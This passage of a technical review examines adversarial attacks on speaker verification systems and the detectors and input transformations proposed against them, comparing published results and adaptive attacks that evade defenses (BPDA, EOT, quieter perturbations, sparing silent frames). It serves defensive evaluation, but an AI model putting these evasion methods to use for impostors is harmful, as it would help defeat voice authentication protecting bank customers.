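| Both methods on x-vector system | JSMA on x-vector system | 99.09% | 0.92% |

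The detection EER is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the rate of missed attacks, so 50% is no better than chance. In the second row, the detection EER is far better than one would expect from the accuracy, because the network still gave attacked recordings higher scores than genuine ones but had learned the wrong threshold for the new attack. An operator could correct the threshold only with examples of that attack. In the fourth row, changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the network couldn't separate JSMA recordings from genuine ones at all.

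Detection also depended on the size of the perturbations used in training. A network trained on quiet BIM perturbations detected much louder ones almost perfectly, but networks trained on louder ones scored about 49% on the quiet ones, roughly what they would get by calling every recording genuine. Even the quiet perturbations raised the x-vector system's EER from 5.97% to 39.87%.

### Recognizing the type of attack

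A network can also learn to distinguish between types of attack, which could help investigators link several recordings to the same attacker. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, trained an x-vector network to produce an "attack signature", an embedding of ten numbers that represents the attack instead of the speaker. The training data covered eight kinds of attack with random settings, including versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack under different norms.

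The researchers trained the network on attacks against speaker identification and then tested it on attacks against verification. It gave the correct label, either genuine speech or one of the eight attacks, in 84.6% of cases. Depending on the attack, it labeled between 1.4% and 4.5% of attacked recordings as genuine. It also labeled 5.9% of genuine recordings as attacks, which would be a high false alarm rate for a bank.

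These figures are for attacks included in the network's training data. In a harder test, Villalba and colleagues left all Carlini-Wagner attacks out of training and checked whether the system could recognize them as new. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), from the same university, repeated this test with an improved method in *AdvEst*. They reasoned that the speech in a recording carries no information about the attack and only interferes with the signature network's classification. A separate network therefore estimates the clean speech x̂ from an attacked recording x′, and subtracting x̂ from x′ gives an estimate of the perturbation. The signature network is trained on true perturbations, which the researchers had because they made the attacks themselves, but in use it receives the estimates. For known attacks, this raised classification accuracy from 92.23% to 96.30%.

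| EER for recognizing an unknown attack | Attacked recordings only | Genuine recordings included |
|---|---|---|
| Villalba and colleagues | 19% | 37.3% |
| Joshi and colleagues, earlier method repeated | 21.36% | 42.86% |
| Joshi and colleagues, with estimated perturbations | 9.06% | 37.99% |

The abstracts of both papers quote the result for tests on attacked recordings alone. That result applies only when every recording is already known to be attacked and the detector just has to decide whether the attack is new. An operator doesn't know which recordings are attacked, and most incoming recordings are genuine. With genuine speech included, the improved method gained only about five percentage points and was still wrong more than a third of the time. Both teams found that unknown attacks were easily confused with genuine speech, which would let an attacker in.

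In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) improved on their group's earlier work with a classifier for a simpler task, detecting whether a recording has been attacked at all. They report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.982, falling by at most 0.03 for unknown attacks. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording receives a higher attack score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, a detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at the low false alarm rates that operators need.

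### Measuring how far the score moves

The second design uses the fragility of perturbations, the same property that makes purifiers work. Let s(x) be the verification score of a recording x against the claimed speaker's enrolled voice, and let g be some processing that changes speech only slightly. The detector computes both scores and applies the rule

$$d(x) = |s(x) - s(g(x))|, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } d(x) > \tau$$

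Suppose a legitimate user's recording scores 0.70 before processing and 0.68 after it. An impostor's attacked recording scores 0.60 before and 0.25 after, because the processing has disrupted the perturbation. The scores shift by 0.02 and 0.35, so a detector with a threshold τ of 0.10 flags only the attacked recording. If the detector doesn't flag a recording, the verifier uses the original score to accept or reject the speaker.

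The operator sets τ with genuine speech alone. Given a set G of genuine trials and an acceptable false alarm rate α, τ is the value for which

$$\frac{|\{x \in G : d(x) > \tau\}|}{|G|} = \alpha$$

With 10,000 genuine trials and α = 1%, the operator sorts the shifts and places τ between the 100th and 101st largest. The calculation uses no attacks, so the threshold can't overfit to one attack method. However, it works as intended only if the genuine speech resembles what the system will receive later.

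Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, a bank that receives one attack in 10,000 calls would reject about 100 genuine customers for every attack. At 0.01%, it would reject about one. But a threshold that strict is hard to estimate because only one of the 10,000 shifts lies above it, so a different sample of calls could give a quite different value.

### What to change in the recording

*Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) used a neural vocoder for g. A vocoder is a network that generates a waveform from a spectrogram. Because it is trained on natural speech, it tends to regenerate the voice without the finer details of a perturbation.

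*Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) compared this with many alternatives under the same conditions. The attacker applied BIM to VoxCeleb1 trials with full knowledge of the verifier, but not of the detector. Without a defense, the verifier accepted about 95% of the attacked impostor recordings. The table gives the share of attacked recordings that each detector flagged.

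| Processing | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder | 97.51% | 94.07% | 86.33% |
| HiFi-GAN, a vocoder | 94.48% | 79.42% | 54.13% |
| Encodec, a neural codec | 95.90% | 90.71% | 83.32% |
| Gaussian noise at 25 dB | 97.16% | 92.92% | 86.62% |
| Gaussian noise at 15 dB | 89.31% | 81.23% | 69.75% |
| Median filter | 64.28% | 17.19% | 6.36% |
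| Demucs, a speech denoiser | 44.84% | 19.11% | 2.39% |
| Ensemble of vocoders, codec and noise | 98.63% | 97.13% | 95.15% |

Adding a little noise worked about as well as the best vocoder and needs no neural network. Stronger noise did worse, probably because it also shifts the scores of genuine speech, which forces the operator to raise τ. Filters have the same drawback. Demucs was trained to remove ordinary background noise, which is quite different from an adversarial perturbation.

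The ensemble in the last row combines two vocoders, a codec, and noise at three levels, so each recording gets six score shifts. The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the shifts of genuine recordings, which are mostly close to zero, and flagged any recording whose shifts were too improbable under the model. The gain was largest at the strictest setting, a false alarm rate of 0.01%. There, 2.15% of attacked impostors passed both the detector and the verifier, compared with 13.19% when Parallel WaveGAN was the only processing. The verifier's EER on genuine speech stayed at 2.88%. But each extra kind of processing requires another pass through the verifier, and BIM was the only attack in the comparison.

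Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *LMD*, trained a network to choose the change. Their learnable mask detector (LMD) computes the recording's spectrogram and multiplies each cell by a value from a mask M. It then converts the result back into a waveform and scores it. The network learns to remove as much of the spectrogram as possible without moving the score of genuine speech, by minimizing

$$\|M\|_1 + \lambda_s \max(0, |s - \hat{s}| - m) + \lambda_b \|M \odot (1-M)\|_2^2$$

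Here s and ŝ are the scores before and after masking. The first term grows with how much of the spectrogram the mask keeps. The second penalizes only score shifts larger than a margin m of 0.05, and the third pushes the mask's values toward 0 or 1. After training, the network removes mostly low-energy regions, which contribute little to the score of genuine speech but contain much of the perturbation. Training uses only genuine speech, but the developer needs access to the verifier's gradients.

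The LMD experiments included an important control. The researchers added white noise to the genuine recordings until they had the same signal-to-noise ratio as the attacked ones, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing noise. For BIM attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, the detection EERs were:

| Detector | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder | 11.50% | 4.30% | 1.30% | 2.00% |
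| LMD, nearly binary mask | 16.10% | 6.70% | 0.80% | 1.20% |
| LMD, soft mask | 7.70% | 3.60% | 4.10% | 6.70% |
| Fixed mask that removes the highest frequencies | 24.70% | 14.00% | 5.80% | 6.70% |

Even a fixed mask separated most strong attacks from genuine speech, and an untrained LMD with a random mask had an EER of about 16%. Evidently, the processing doesn't have to be exactly right to disrupt these perturbations. Training improved LMD but did not put it clearly ahead of the vocoder. When the researchers pooled all the BIM attacks and set the threshold for 1% false alarms, the vocoder detected 93.15% of the attacks and the better version of LMD detected 91.07%.

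The weakest attacks were the hardest to detect, because a perturbation that has barely moved the score leaves little for the processing to undo. This matters most for transfer attacks, in which perturbations computed on one verifier are submitted to another. Most detection EERs against these attacks were between 36% and 55%, close to chance. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to failed attacks, since at most 23% of the transferred recordings fooled the second verifier. Excluding the failures lowered the EER, but it was still above 20%, and the successful recordings had only just crossed the second verifier's threshold.

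An attacker could aim for such recordings. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and an impostor's natural voice already scores 0.35 against the victim. A perturbation that raises the score to 0.41 would get the impostor accepted. Processing that removes the whole perturbation but leaves the voice intact would shift the score by only 0.06, barely more than the margin LMD allows for genuine speech. Detection by score shift therefore works best against attackers whose natural voices are unlike the victim's. A purifier might do better in this example, because it would return the score to below the threshold.

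Researchers have continued to look for better ways to process speech for detection. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) compared 15 neural codecs, which compress speech into a short code and reconstruct it. The Descript codec had the highest detection rate and outperformed seven earlier methods. *MDD* (Mask Diffusion Detector, 2025) uses a generative model that combines spectrogram masking with diffusion, which gradually adds noise and learns to remove it. A text guides the reconstruction, and training requires no attacked speech. Bai and colleagues also report detection results for their 2026 noise predictor, which is mainly a purifier.

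Another option is to change the verifier instead of the recording. In 2021, Peng, Li and Lee proposed "twin models", in which an accurate but fragile verifier and a more robust one score the same recording, and a classifier trained on genuine speech checks whether the scores are consistent. Chen and colleagues point out that this requires a robust verifier, which is rare. A robust verifier that was equally accurate would also reduce the need for a detector.

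### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

In the comparisons so far, the attacker tried only to fool the verifier. An attacker who knows about a score-shift detector has two conditions to meet: the score must reach the verifier's threshold, and it must not move by more than τ under processing. Both fit into one objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; s(x+\delta) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x+\delta) - \tau\big)$$

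The second term is zero while the shift stays within the permitted range and becomes a penalty beyond it. PGD can optimize the sum as before, with BPDA for processing without a usable gradient and EOT for random processing. The weight λ needs tuning because the detector flags the recording if λ is too small, and the verifier rejects it if λ is too large. Against a detection network, the attacker subtracts the network's attack score instead. For an ensemble, the attacker can add one penalty for each kind of processing.

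Such an attack can be designed to survive the processing. If g is a low-pass filter, for example, the perturbation moves below the cutoff frequency, so the scores with and without filtering rise together and the shift stays small.

Li et al., Villalba et al. and Joshi et al. report no attack of this kind on their networks, and Wu et al. report none on their ensemble. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* leaves tests against attackers who know the method to future work.

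The LMD study did test informed attackers, against both LMD and the vocoder. Its attacker computed the perturbation through the detector's processing, to raise the score of the processed recording. With 50 steps of BIM against ECAPA-TDNN, the results were:

| Detector | Fools the verifier unprocessed | Fools the verifier after processing | Detection EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder | 69.2% | 83.7% | 12.5% |
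| LMD, nearly binary mask | 3.5% | 82.8% | 1.7% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that an attacker can fool the verifier either with or without LMD's processing, but not both at once. The attack they describe tried to raise only the score after processing. Processing therefore raised the scores of attacked recordings sharply instead of lowering them, and the detector flagged the recordings for this large change. An attack that tried to raise both scores would test LMD much better.

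The two goals can be compatible. With the vocoder, 69.2% of the recordings fooled the verifier one way and 83.7% the other, so at least 52.9% must have fooled it both ways, although the attacker had worked on only one of the scores. The vocoder's detection EER rose from 1.3% when the attacker lacked this knowledge to 12.5% when the attacker had it.

### Looking for noise in the pauses

Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, took a different approach, with a detector that doesn't use the verifier at all. Natural speech contains very little energy at high frequencies during pauses. FAKEBOB's noise-like perturbations continue through the pauses. The detector, MEH-FEST, computes a short-time Fourier transform S, which gives the strength of each frequency k in each short frame m. It then finds the frame with the least energy between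 7 and 8 kHz:

$$E = \min_m \sum_{k \ge f_t} |S[k,m]|^2$$

where $f_t$ corresponds to 7 kHz. In one example, E was 0.0000077 for the original recording and 0.0019 for the attacked version, about 250 times as much. The detector flags a recording if E exceeds a threshold D, set at the mean of E over genuine recordings plus three standard deviations.

The tests of MEH-FEST used LibriSpeech recordings and FAKEBOB attacks on i-vector and GMM systems. MEH-FEST flagged none of the 120 unattacked test recordings, but with a sample of this size the true false alarm rate could easily be 2%. The highest E among those recordings was 0.000151, just below the threshold of 0.000152. MEH-FEST flagged every attack on the i-vector systems and all but one of the 1,872 attacked recordings on the GMM systems. The one it missed had failed to fool the verifier. Processing took about 3 milliseconds per recording.

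Chen also calculated how quiet a perturbation must be to escape the detector. For white noise with standard deviation σ in a recording of about five seconds, the expected value of E is roughly 2,057σ². Setting this equal to D gives σ = 0.00027, or about nine units in 16-bit audio. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore lower FAKEBOB's limit on the change per sample. When the limit was lowered from the usual 0.002 to 0.00025, the detector missed 93.16% of the attacked recordings. However, the attack's success rate against the GMM systems fell from 90.24% to 42.06%, and the total computation time rose from 31 to almost 144 hours. These figures imply that at least about 35% of the attempts still both fooled the verifier and escaped the detector.

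As a remedy, Chen proposed combining MEH-FEST with the group's earlier noise defense. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut the success rate of these quiet attacks from 42.06% to 7.35%, with little effect on genuine speech. But the attacker in this test knew about the detector and not the noise, and computed the perturbations on a system without it. The group's later experiments with louder perturbations showed how much such an attacker can gain by aiming for a larger margin above the threshold.

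The second adaptive attack leaves the quietest frame unperturbed. E then keeps its original value, and MEH-FEST cannot distinguish the recordings. The defender can respond by measuring the second-quietest frame, the attacker by sparing two frames, and so on. Chen measured what happens when the attacker spares n frames and the defender measures the next one:

| Frames spared | Attack success on GMM system | False alarms | Missed attacks |
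|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.24% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90.66% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90.03% | 1.67% | 0% |
| 20 | 86.81% | 2.5% | 60.26% |
| 30 | 85.37% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 76.86% | 5.83% | 100% |

The success column counts recordings that fool the verifier, whether or not the detector flags them. Chen found better thresholds by examining the results by hand, which lowered the miss rate at 20 frames to 0.43%, with 5.83% false alarms. At 50 frames, the detector still misclassified about a third of the genuine recordings and a third of the attacked ones.

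In every row, the defender responds after the attacker and knows how many frames the attacker has spared. An adaptive test normally lets the attacker respond to the detector, since the operator has to deploy a detector before anyone can attack it. Chen notes that an attacker who spares at least as many frames as the detector ranks can always avoid it. Sparing one frame is enough to avoid the original MEH-FEST, and the attack still succeeds against the verifier just as often. Neither adaptive attack kept the perturbation below 7 kHz, which might have been simpler.

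### Six distortions and an attack on all of them

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, built a detector with adaptive attackers in mind from the start. They first tested 15 ways of distorting a recording. For each one, they measured how much further the score dropped for attacked recordings than for genuine ones, under a PGD attack on ECAPA-TDNN. They then repeated the attack with an objective that rewarded fooling the verifier both with and without the distortion, the combination missing from the LMD study. A selection of the results follows:

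| Distortion | Extra drop in score, attacker unaware | Extra drop in score, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Codec | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Quantization | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 |

A negative value means the attacked recordings were more stable than genuine speech, so a score-shift detector based on that distortion would be useless. Added noise was the most robust distortion, although the strength of this result depends on how many random draws the attacker averaged over. For Griffin-Lim, an algorithm that reconstructs a waveform from a spectrogram, the extra drop rose from 0.40 to 0.48 when the attacker knew it was used. This suggests that the gradient approximation for that step was poor, since more knowledge shouldn't make an attack worse.

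The finished detector, FraudWhistler, applies noise and quantization at two strengths each, along with a codec, reverberation, and the random removal of short stretches of audio and of frequency bands. It feeds the resulting score shifts, and statistics such as their mean and variance, to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary around genuine examples.

Wang and colleagues tested FraudWhistler on 300 genuine and 500 attacked recordings, using five attack methods that took no account of the detector. In the verification task, it detected 87.8% of the attacks, compared with 80.6% for an earlier detector. The paper's headline accuracy of 98.7% also counts as successes the attacks that the detector missed but the verifier rejected. With the detector added, the share of genuine recordings handled correctly fell from 99.67% to 94.33%, so the false alarm rate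 was around 5%, much higher than the rates in the ensemble comparison. The researchers put the added computing time at about 3 milliseconds, but this appears to cover only the distortions and the classifier. The verifier must also score each altered copy, which adds about 180 milliseconds per copy if the copies are scored one after another. The team also tested the detector on attacks played through a loudspeaker.

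The adaptive attack extended the joint objective to all six distortions. With L as the loss for missing the target speaker t and $d_i$ as the distortions, the attacker minimized

$$L(s(x+\delta), t) + \sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i \, L(s(d_i(x+\delta)), t)$$

using BPDA for quantization and EOT for the four random distortions. The weights $c_i$ set how much each distortion counts. Success rose steadily with the permitted size of the perturbation. By the time it reached about 75%, the signal-to-noise ratio had dropped below 15 dB, which means that the perturbation had more than a sixth of the amplitude of the speech.

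To judge how noticeable the perturbations were, the researchers asked 31 volunteers to sort 60 recordings into genuine and attacked. Louder perturbations were easier for people to recognize and harder for FraudWhistler to stop. At the loudness where people and FraudWhistler did equally well, each was right in 84% of cases, and the paper gives this as the accuracy "in the worst case against an adaptive adversary". That is the worst case only if a person also listens to every recording. An automated telephone service has no such listener and would have to rely on the detector alone against louder attacks.

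A stronger attack also seems possible. The objective makes the scores of the altered copies agree, but it doesn't include the SVM, which may flag other irregularities that an attacker could learn to avoid. Unlike the formula, the algorithm in the paper's appendix distorts the original speech before adding the perturbation, as $d_i(x)+\delta$. If the experiments followed the appendix, the attacker never calculated how the distortions would affect the perturbation, and the measured success rates are lower than an informed attacker could achieve.

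## Input transformations tested by attackers who know them

The distortions that detectors use to reveal attacks can also serve as a defense on their own, if the system transforms every recording and scores only the transformed version. An informed attacker has one score to raise instead of two, so the adaptive attack is easier to set up. Two research groups ran such attacks on many transformations in 2021 and 2022. Both groups' results depended heavily on how well the attacker's gradient represented the transformation.

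### Noise, generative models and a vocoder

Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) compared four defenses that process the input of an x-vector network. Their main task was identification. The network had to name the speaker of 1,283 LibriSpeech recordings by 40 people, and an attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong name. The researchers left out non-adaptive attacks because such attacks make defenses look better than they are. The four defenses were:

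- Added noise. The system adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is very audible. This cut accuracy on unattacked recordings from 100% to 87.3%, but fine-tuning the network on noisy speech brought it back to 98.0%.
- DefenseGAN. A generator network learns to produce spectrograms of natural speech. For each recording, the system searches for the generator input whose output comes closest to the recording's spectrogram. The results were too smooth to identify speakers well, so the researchers blended them half and half with the original.
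- A variational autoencoder (VAE). This network squeezes the spectrogram into a compact code and reconstructs it, in the hope that the code has no room for a small perturbation.
- A vocoder. The system regenerates every recording with Parallel WaveGAN, which others later used for detection.

DefenseGAN's search has no usable gradient, so the researchers attacked it with BPDA, substituting the identity function's gradient. The VAE and the vocoder are differentiable, and the researchers attacked each twice. They first used BPDA, to represent an attacker who cannot read the defense's parameters, and then computed exact gradients through the whole system. The table gives the network's accuracy under BIM, for three limits on the change per sample, and under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

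| Defense | Gradient through the defense | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | BIM, 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Added noise | Exact | 97.8% | 97.7% | 18.9% | 96.9% |
| DefenseGAN | BPDA | 23.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 60.9% |
| VAE | BPDA | 67.2% | 12.7% | 0.9% | 56.1% |
| VAE | Exact | 35.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder | BPDA | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
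| Vocoder | Exact | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise, then vocoder | BPDA | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Noise, then vocoder | Exact | 93.3% | 86.7% | 14.4% | 92.8% |

With a perturbation limit of 0.01, the vocoder keeps accuracy at 99.5% against BPDA, but accuracy drops to 0.8% when the attacker uses exact gradients with the same limit. More computation did not reveal this weakness, since extra steps help little if the gradient points the wrong way. Against BPDA attacks with 50 and 100 steps, some of them from ten random starting points, the vocoder still improved accuracy by more than 97 points on average.

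The 99.5% therefore depends on the attacker having no better approximation of the vocoder than the identity function. Keeping the vocoder secret is weak protection, because its design is public and an attacker could train a similar one.

According to the paper's abstract, adding noise and then applying the vocoder gives an average accuracy of 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended network. The 93% covers only the BPDA attacks. With exact gradients, the average is roughly 75%. Both averages include attacks that barely lowered the undefended network's accuracy, such as the single-step FGSM, under which it kept 92.3% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also a lenient test, because it was set to stop as soon as the network made a mistake, which leaves the recordings close to the decision boundary.

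Once the attacker has exact gradients, the vocoder adds no protection beyond that of the noise. At a limit of 0.01, noise alone kept 97.7% accuracy, while noise plus the vocoder kept 86.7%. The attack on the noise defense did not use EOT, and Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that this gave a false sense of robustness. In their own tests, added noise became ineffective once the attacker used EOT. However, their noise was much quieter and their system was not fine-tuned on noisy speech, so their result does not show how far the 97.7% would have fallen. Voting over many noisy copies can support a mathematical proof of robustness, but the 2021 defense used only one noisy copy per recording and has no such guarantee.

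### The cost of noise in verification

The researchers also tested the vocoder in verification, on about 37,000 VoxCeleb1 trials, against an attacker who used exact gradients. The attacker knew the enrollment recording and altered the test recording. The researchers cut the test recordings to five seconds so that the whole system would fit in a graphics card's memory. The table shows the EERs.

| Defense | No attack | BIM, 0.0001 | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner |
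|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20% | 48.89% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Vocoder | 3.08% | 23.98% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 41.97% |
| Noise (0.1), then vocoder | 21.29% | 22.28% | 27.89% | 49.48% | 21.23% |

A limit of 0.0001 allows a change of about three units per sample in 16-bit audio. The vocoder halved the error at that limit but had no effect at a limit ten times higher. The higher limit, about 33 units, is half of what FAKEBOB normally uses. Adding noise helped against the stronger attacks, but it raised the error on unattacked speech almost tenfold. In speaker identification, twice as much noise had lowered accuracy by only a few points.

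Identifying a speaker among 40 known people is much easier than verification. The right speaker only has to score higher than 39 others, and noise that slightly distorts every voice may not change who scores highest. A verifier has to decide whether two recordings come from the same person without having trained on either speaker, and it can tolerate a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Fourteen ways to alter a waveform

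Chen and colleagues ran the broadest adaptive test of transformations, with 22 of them and seven attacks. Eight of the transformations merge similar frames in the table of features, and the best of these worked well when combined with retraining. The other 14 change the waveform itself:

- Quantization rounds each sample to a multiple of 512 in 16-bit audio, so every value between −256 and 256 becomes zero. The attacks with a fixed limit could change each sample by at most about 66 units, and most samples therefore round to the same value with or without the perturbation.
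- Added noise is random and 16 dB below the speech, or about 16% of its amplitude.
- Smoothing replaces each sample with the mean of 17 neighboring samples, about a millisecond of sound, or with the median of seven. Both weaken rapid changes.
- Down-sampling reduces the sampling rate to 45% of the original and then restores it. Frequencies above 3,600 Hz are lost.
- Band filtering takes two forms. The low-pass filter keeps frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, and the band-pass filter also removes the lowest frequencies, which leaves roughly the range of a traditional telephone.
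- Speech compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice. Opus, Speex, AMR and one version each of AAC and MP3 use a constant bit rate. Second versions of AAC and MP3 vary the rate, spending more bits where the sound needs them.

The researchers attacked a pre-trained i-vector system with PLDA scoring. They enrolled ten LibriSpeech speakers and tested the system on 100 recordings of each. Without an attack, it correctly identified the speaker in 99.8% of the recordings. They chose each transformation's settings by its performance against FGSM, the weakest attack, and did not retrain the system on transformed speech. They saved every attacked recording as 16-bit audio before testing it, because the rounding can spoil a very small perturbation.

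The first round of tests was non-adaptive. The next table shows accuracy for some of the transformations.

| Transformation | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quantization | 86.8% | 86.8% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 89.1% | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| Mean smoothing | 98.1% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Median smoothing | 83.9% | 77.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
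| Down-sampling | 91.8% | 77.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 84.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus, constant rate | 88.6% | 84.0% | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| AMR, constant rate | 96.8% | 94.8% | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| AAC, constant rate | 92.7% | 83.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| AAC, variable rate | 99.8% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every transformation in the table did well against the quiet Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which stop just past the decision boundary. PGD continues past that point, and mean smoothing, filtering and variable-rate compression failed completely against it, even though the attacker knew nothing about these defenses. A low-pass filter gave 84.6% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner, so an operator who had tested it only against that attack might have deployed it.

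Quantization and added noise did best against PGD, but they lowered accuracy on unattacked speech by more than ten points. With these defenses, the system was more accurate against 100 steps of PGD than against ten. The extra steps made the perturbation more effective on the undefended system without making it much louder, but apparently also fitted it too closely to that system to remain effective after the transformation.

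Kenansville, a black-box attack, splits speech into components and removes some of them. None of the 22 transformations raised accuracy above 42% against it, probably because they cannot restore the removed components. But the attack badly distorts the recordings, leaving an average SNR of only 8.73 dB.

### Adapting the attacks

The attacker can compute exact gradients through smoothing, down-sampling and filtering. The researchers used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) with the identity function for quantization and compression, and expectation over transformation (EOT) for added noise. Black-box attackers only had to send their queries through the defense.

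The researchers did not rerun PGD against mean smoothing, down-sampling or the two filters, which it had already defeated. They ran adaptive versions of SirenAttack, a black-box method that moves a swarm of candidate perturbations toward the best ones found so far. At the usual perturbation limit of 0.002 per sample, the adaptive versions did no better than the original against these four transformations. The researchers concluded that the limit was too tight for this search and raised it to 0.02. The table shows accuracy at 0.02, along with results for two codecs under FAKEBOB at 0.002.

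| Transformation | Attack | Attacker ignores the defense | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean smoothing | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Down-sampling | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass filter | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Band-pass filter | SirenAttack, 0.02 | 48.0% | 16.3% |
| AAC, constant rate | FAKEBOB, 0.002 | 76.4% | 23.1% |
| MP3, constant rate | FAKEBOB, 0.002 | 71.1% | 54.2% |

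The 42.0% accuracy with the low-pass filter reflects SirenAttack's weak search rather than robustness, since PGD had reduced accuracy to zero with a perturbation limit one tenth as large. Quantization became less effective against both white-box and black-box attackers once they adapted to it. BPDA works well against quantization because a rounded waveform stays close to the original, which makes the identity function a reasonable substitute for quantization when computing gradients.

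### Codecs and the wrong gradient

Against speech compression, the Carlini-Wagner attack with BPDA reduced accuracy by 70.1 points for variable-rate AAC and by 59.8 points for variable-rate MP3, while the perturbation grew louder by at most 4.1 dB. But against the five constant-rate codecs, FGSM and PGD did no better with BPDA than when they ignored the codec.

The identity function approximates the constant-rate codecs poorly, partly because, as Chen and colleagues found, the codecs' output no longer lines up with the input in time. The variable-rate versions also compressed more gently, which explains why they hardly affected unattacked speech, so the comparison does not prove that the constant bit rate is what defeated BPDA. A harsh variable-rate codec might have defeated it just as well.

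A hypothetical defense shows why misalignment can hinder an attacker without providing real protection. Suppose the system delays every recording by eight samples, or half a millisecond. This has practically no effect on the speaker embedding, but a 1,000 Hz tone repeats every 16 samples, so the delay turns its peaks into troughs. An attacker who substitutes the identity function for the delay when computing the gradient finds a change to the delayed waveform that would raise the score, then applies it at the same positions in the original. The delay inverts the 1,000 Hz part of this change, which then lowers the score, and shifts the phase of other frequencies by different amounts. The attack fails, and the delay looks like a strong defense, but an attacker can defeat it immediately by shifting the gradient eight samples earlier.

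Real codecs shift and reshape sound in more complicated ways, but the same reasoning applies. The researchers suggest aligning the two waveforms before using the identity function. The vocoder tested the year before also generates a new waveform instead of altering the old one, and accuracy fell from 99.5% to 0.8% when the attacker replaced the identity function with the true gradient.

The codec tests provide further evidence that the BPDA attack was too weak. FAKEBOB, which uses only scores, cut accuracy by another 53.3 points when the attacker knew about constant-rate AAC. An attacker who can read every parameter can also run FAKEBOB, so the same knowledge must be useful to them too. They can also ignore the codec and use ordinary PGD, which in ten steps reduced accuracy to 17.4% with Opus, 7.2% with Speex, 6.4% with AMR, 2.8% with constant-rate AAC and zero with constant-rate MP3. The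 true accuracy of each defense against an informed attacker at this limit therefore cannot exceed these figures, whatever BPDA achieves.

The constant-rate codecs forced the attacker to use louder perturbations. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed size limit, still succeeded often with BPDA, but the average SNR of its recordings fell from 52.99 dB to 32.67 dB for AAC and 34.70 dB for MP3. For AAC, the perturbation grew from about 0.2% of the speech amplitude to 2.3%. This is a real disadvantage for the attacker, although the perturbation is still no louder than an ordinary PGD perturbation in the same experiments.

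### Why random defenses held up better against queries

White-box attackers overcame the added noise by using EOT or by aiming further past the decision boundary. FAKEBOB and SirenAttack did not, even though their queries passed through the defense. White-box attackers have the advantage of measuring a gradient, which covers all the samples of the recording at once, so they need to average only a moderate number of draws. In a related experiment on a retrained network, accuracy under added noise stopped falling at about 50 draws per step.

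FAKEBOB receives only one number per query, and the defense's noise distorts the gradient that it estimates from these numbers. The noise also misleads SirenAttack, because a candidate may look like the best in the swarm only because the noise happened to favor it. Kenansville was the only black-box attack that got past the added noise, and Chen and colleagues attribute its success to its larger distortion.

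This advantage for the defender depends partly on how many queries the attacker can make. FAKEBOB used 50 queries per round here, and the researchers raised this to 300 in later experiments on retrained networks to estimate gradients better. NATTACK, a black-box method, had broken randomized defenses for images, but the researchers left adapting it to speaker recognition for future work.

Variable-rate compression also did better against queries than against BPDA. FAKEBOB and SirenAttack were less successful when they queried through variable-rate AAC or MP3 than when they ignored the codec. Chen and colleagues considered this a strength of variable rates and attributed it to the codec reallocating its bits, which makes the score change in jumps. But an attacker can simply ignore the codec, and FAKEBOB then reduced accuracy to 34.6% with AAC and 32.0% with MP3. An attacker with access to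 the parameters could use BPDA, which works well against both codecs.

### Ten speakers and an older system

The i-vector system in these tests was already an older design in 2022. The researchers tested identification instead of verification because they had so many experiments to run, and they expected similar results for verification. They also counted an attack as successful if the system gave any wrong name, which is the hardest kind of attack to defend against. Getting into a particular customer's account is harder for an attacker, because the recording has to match that customer's voice.

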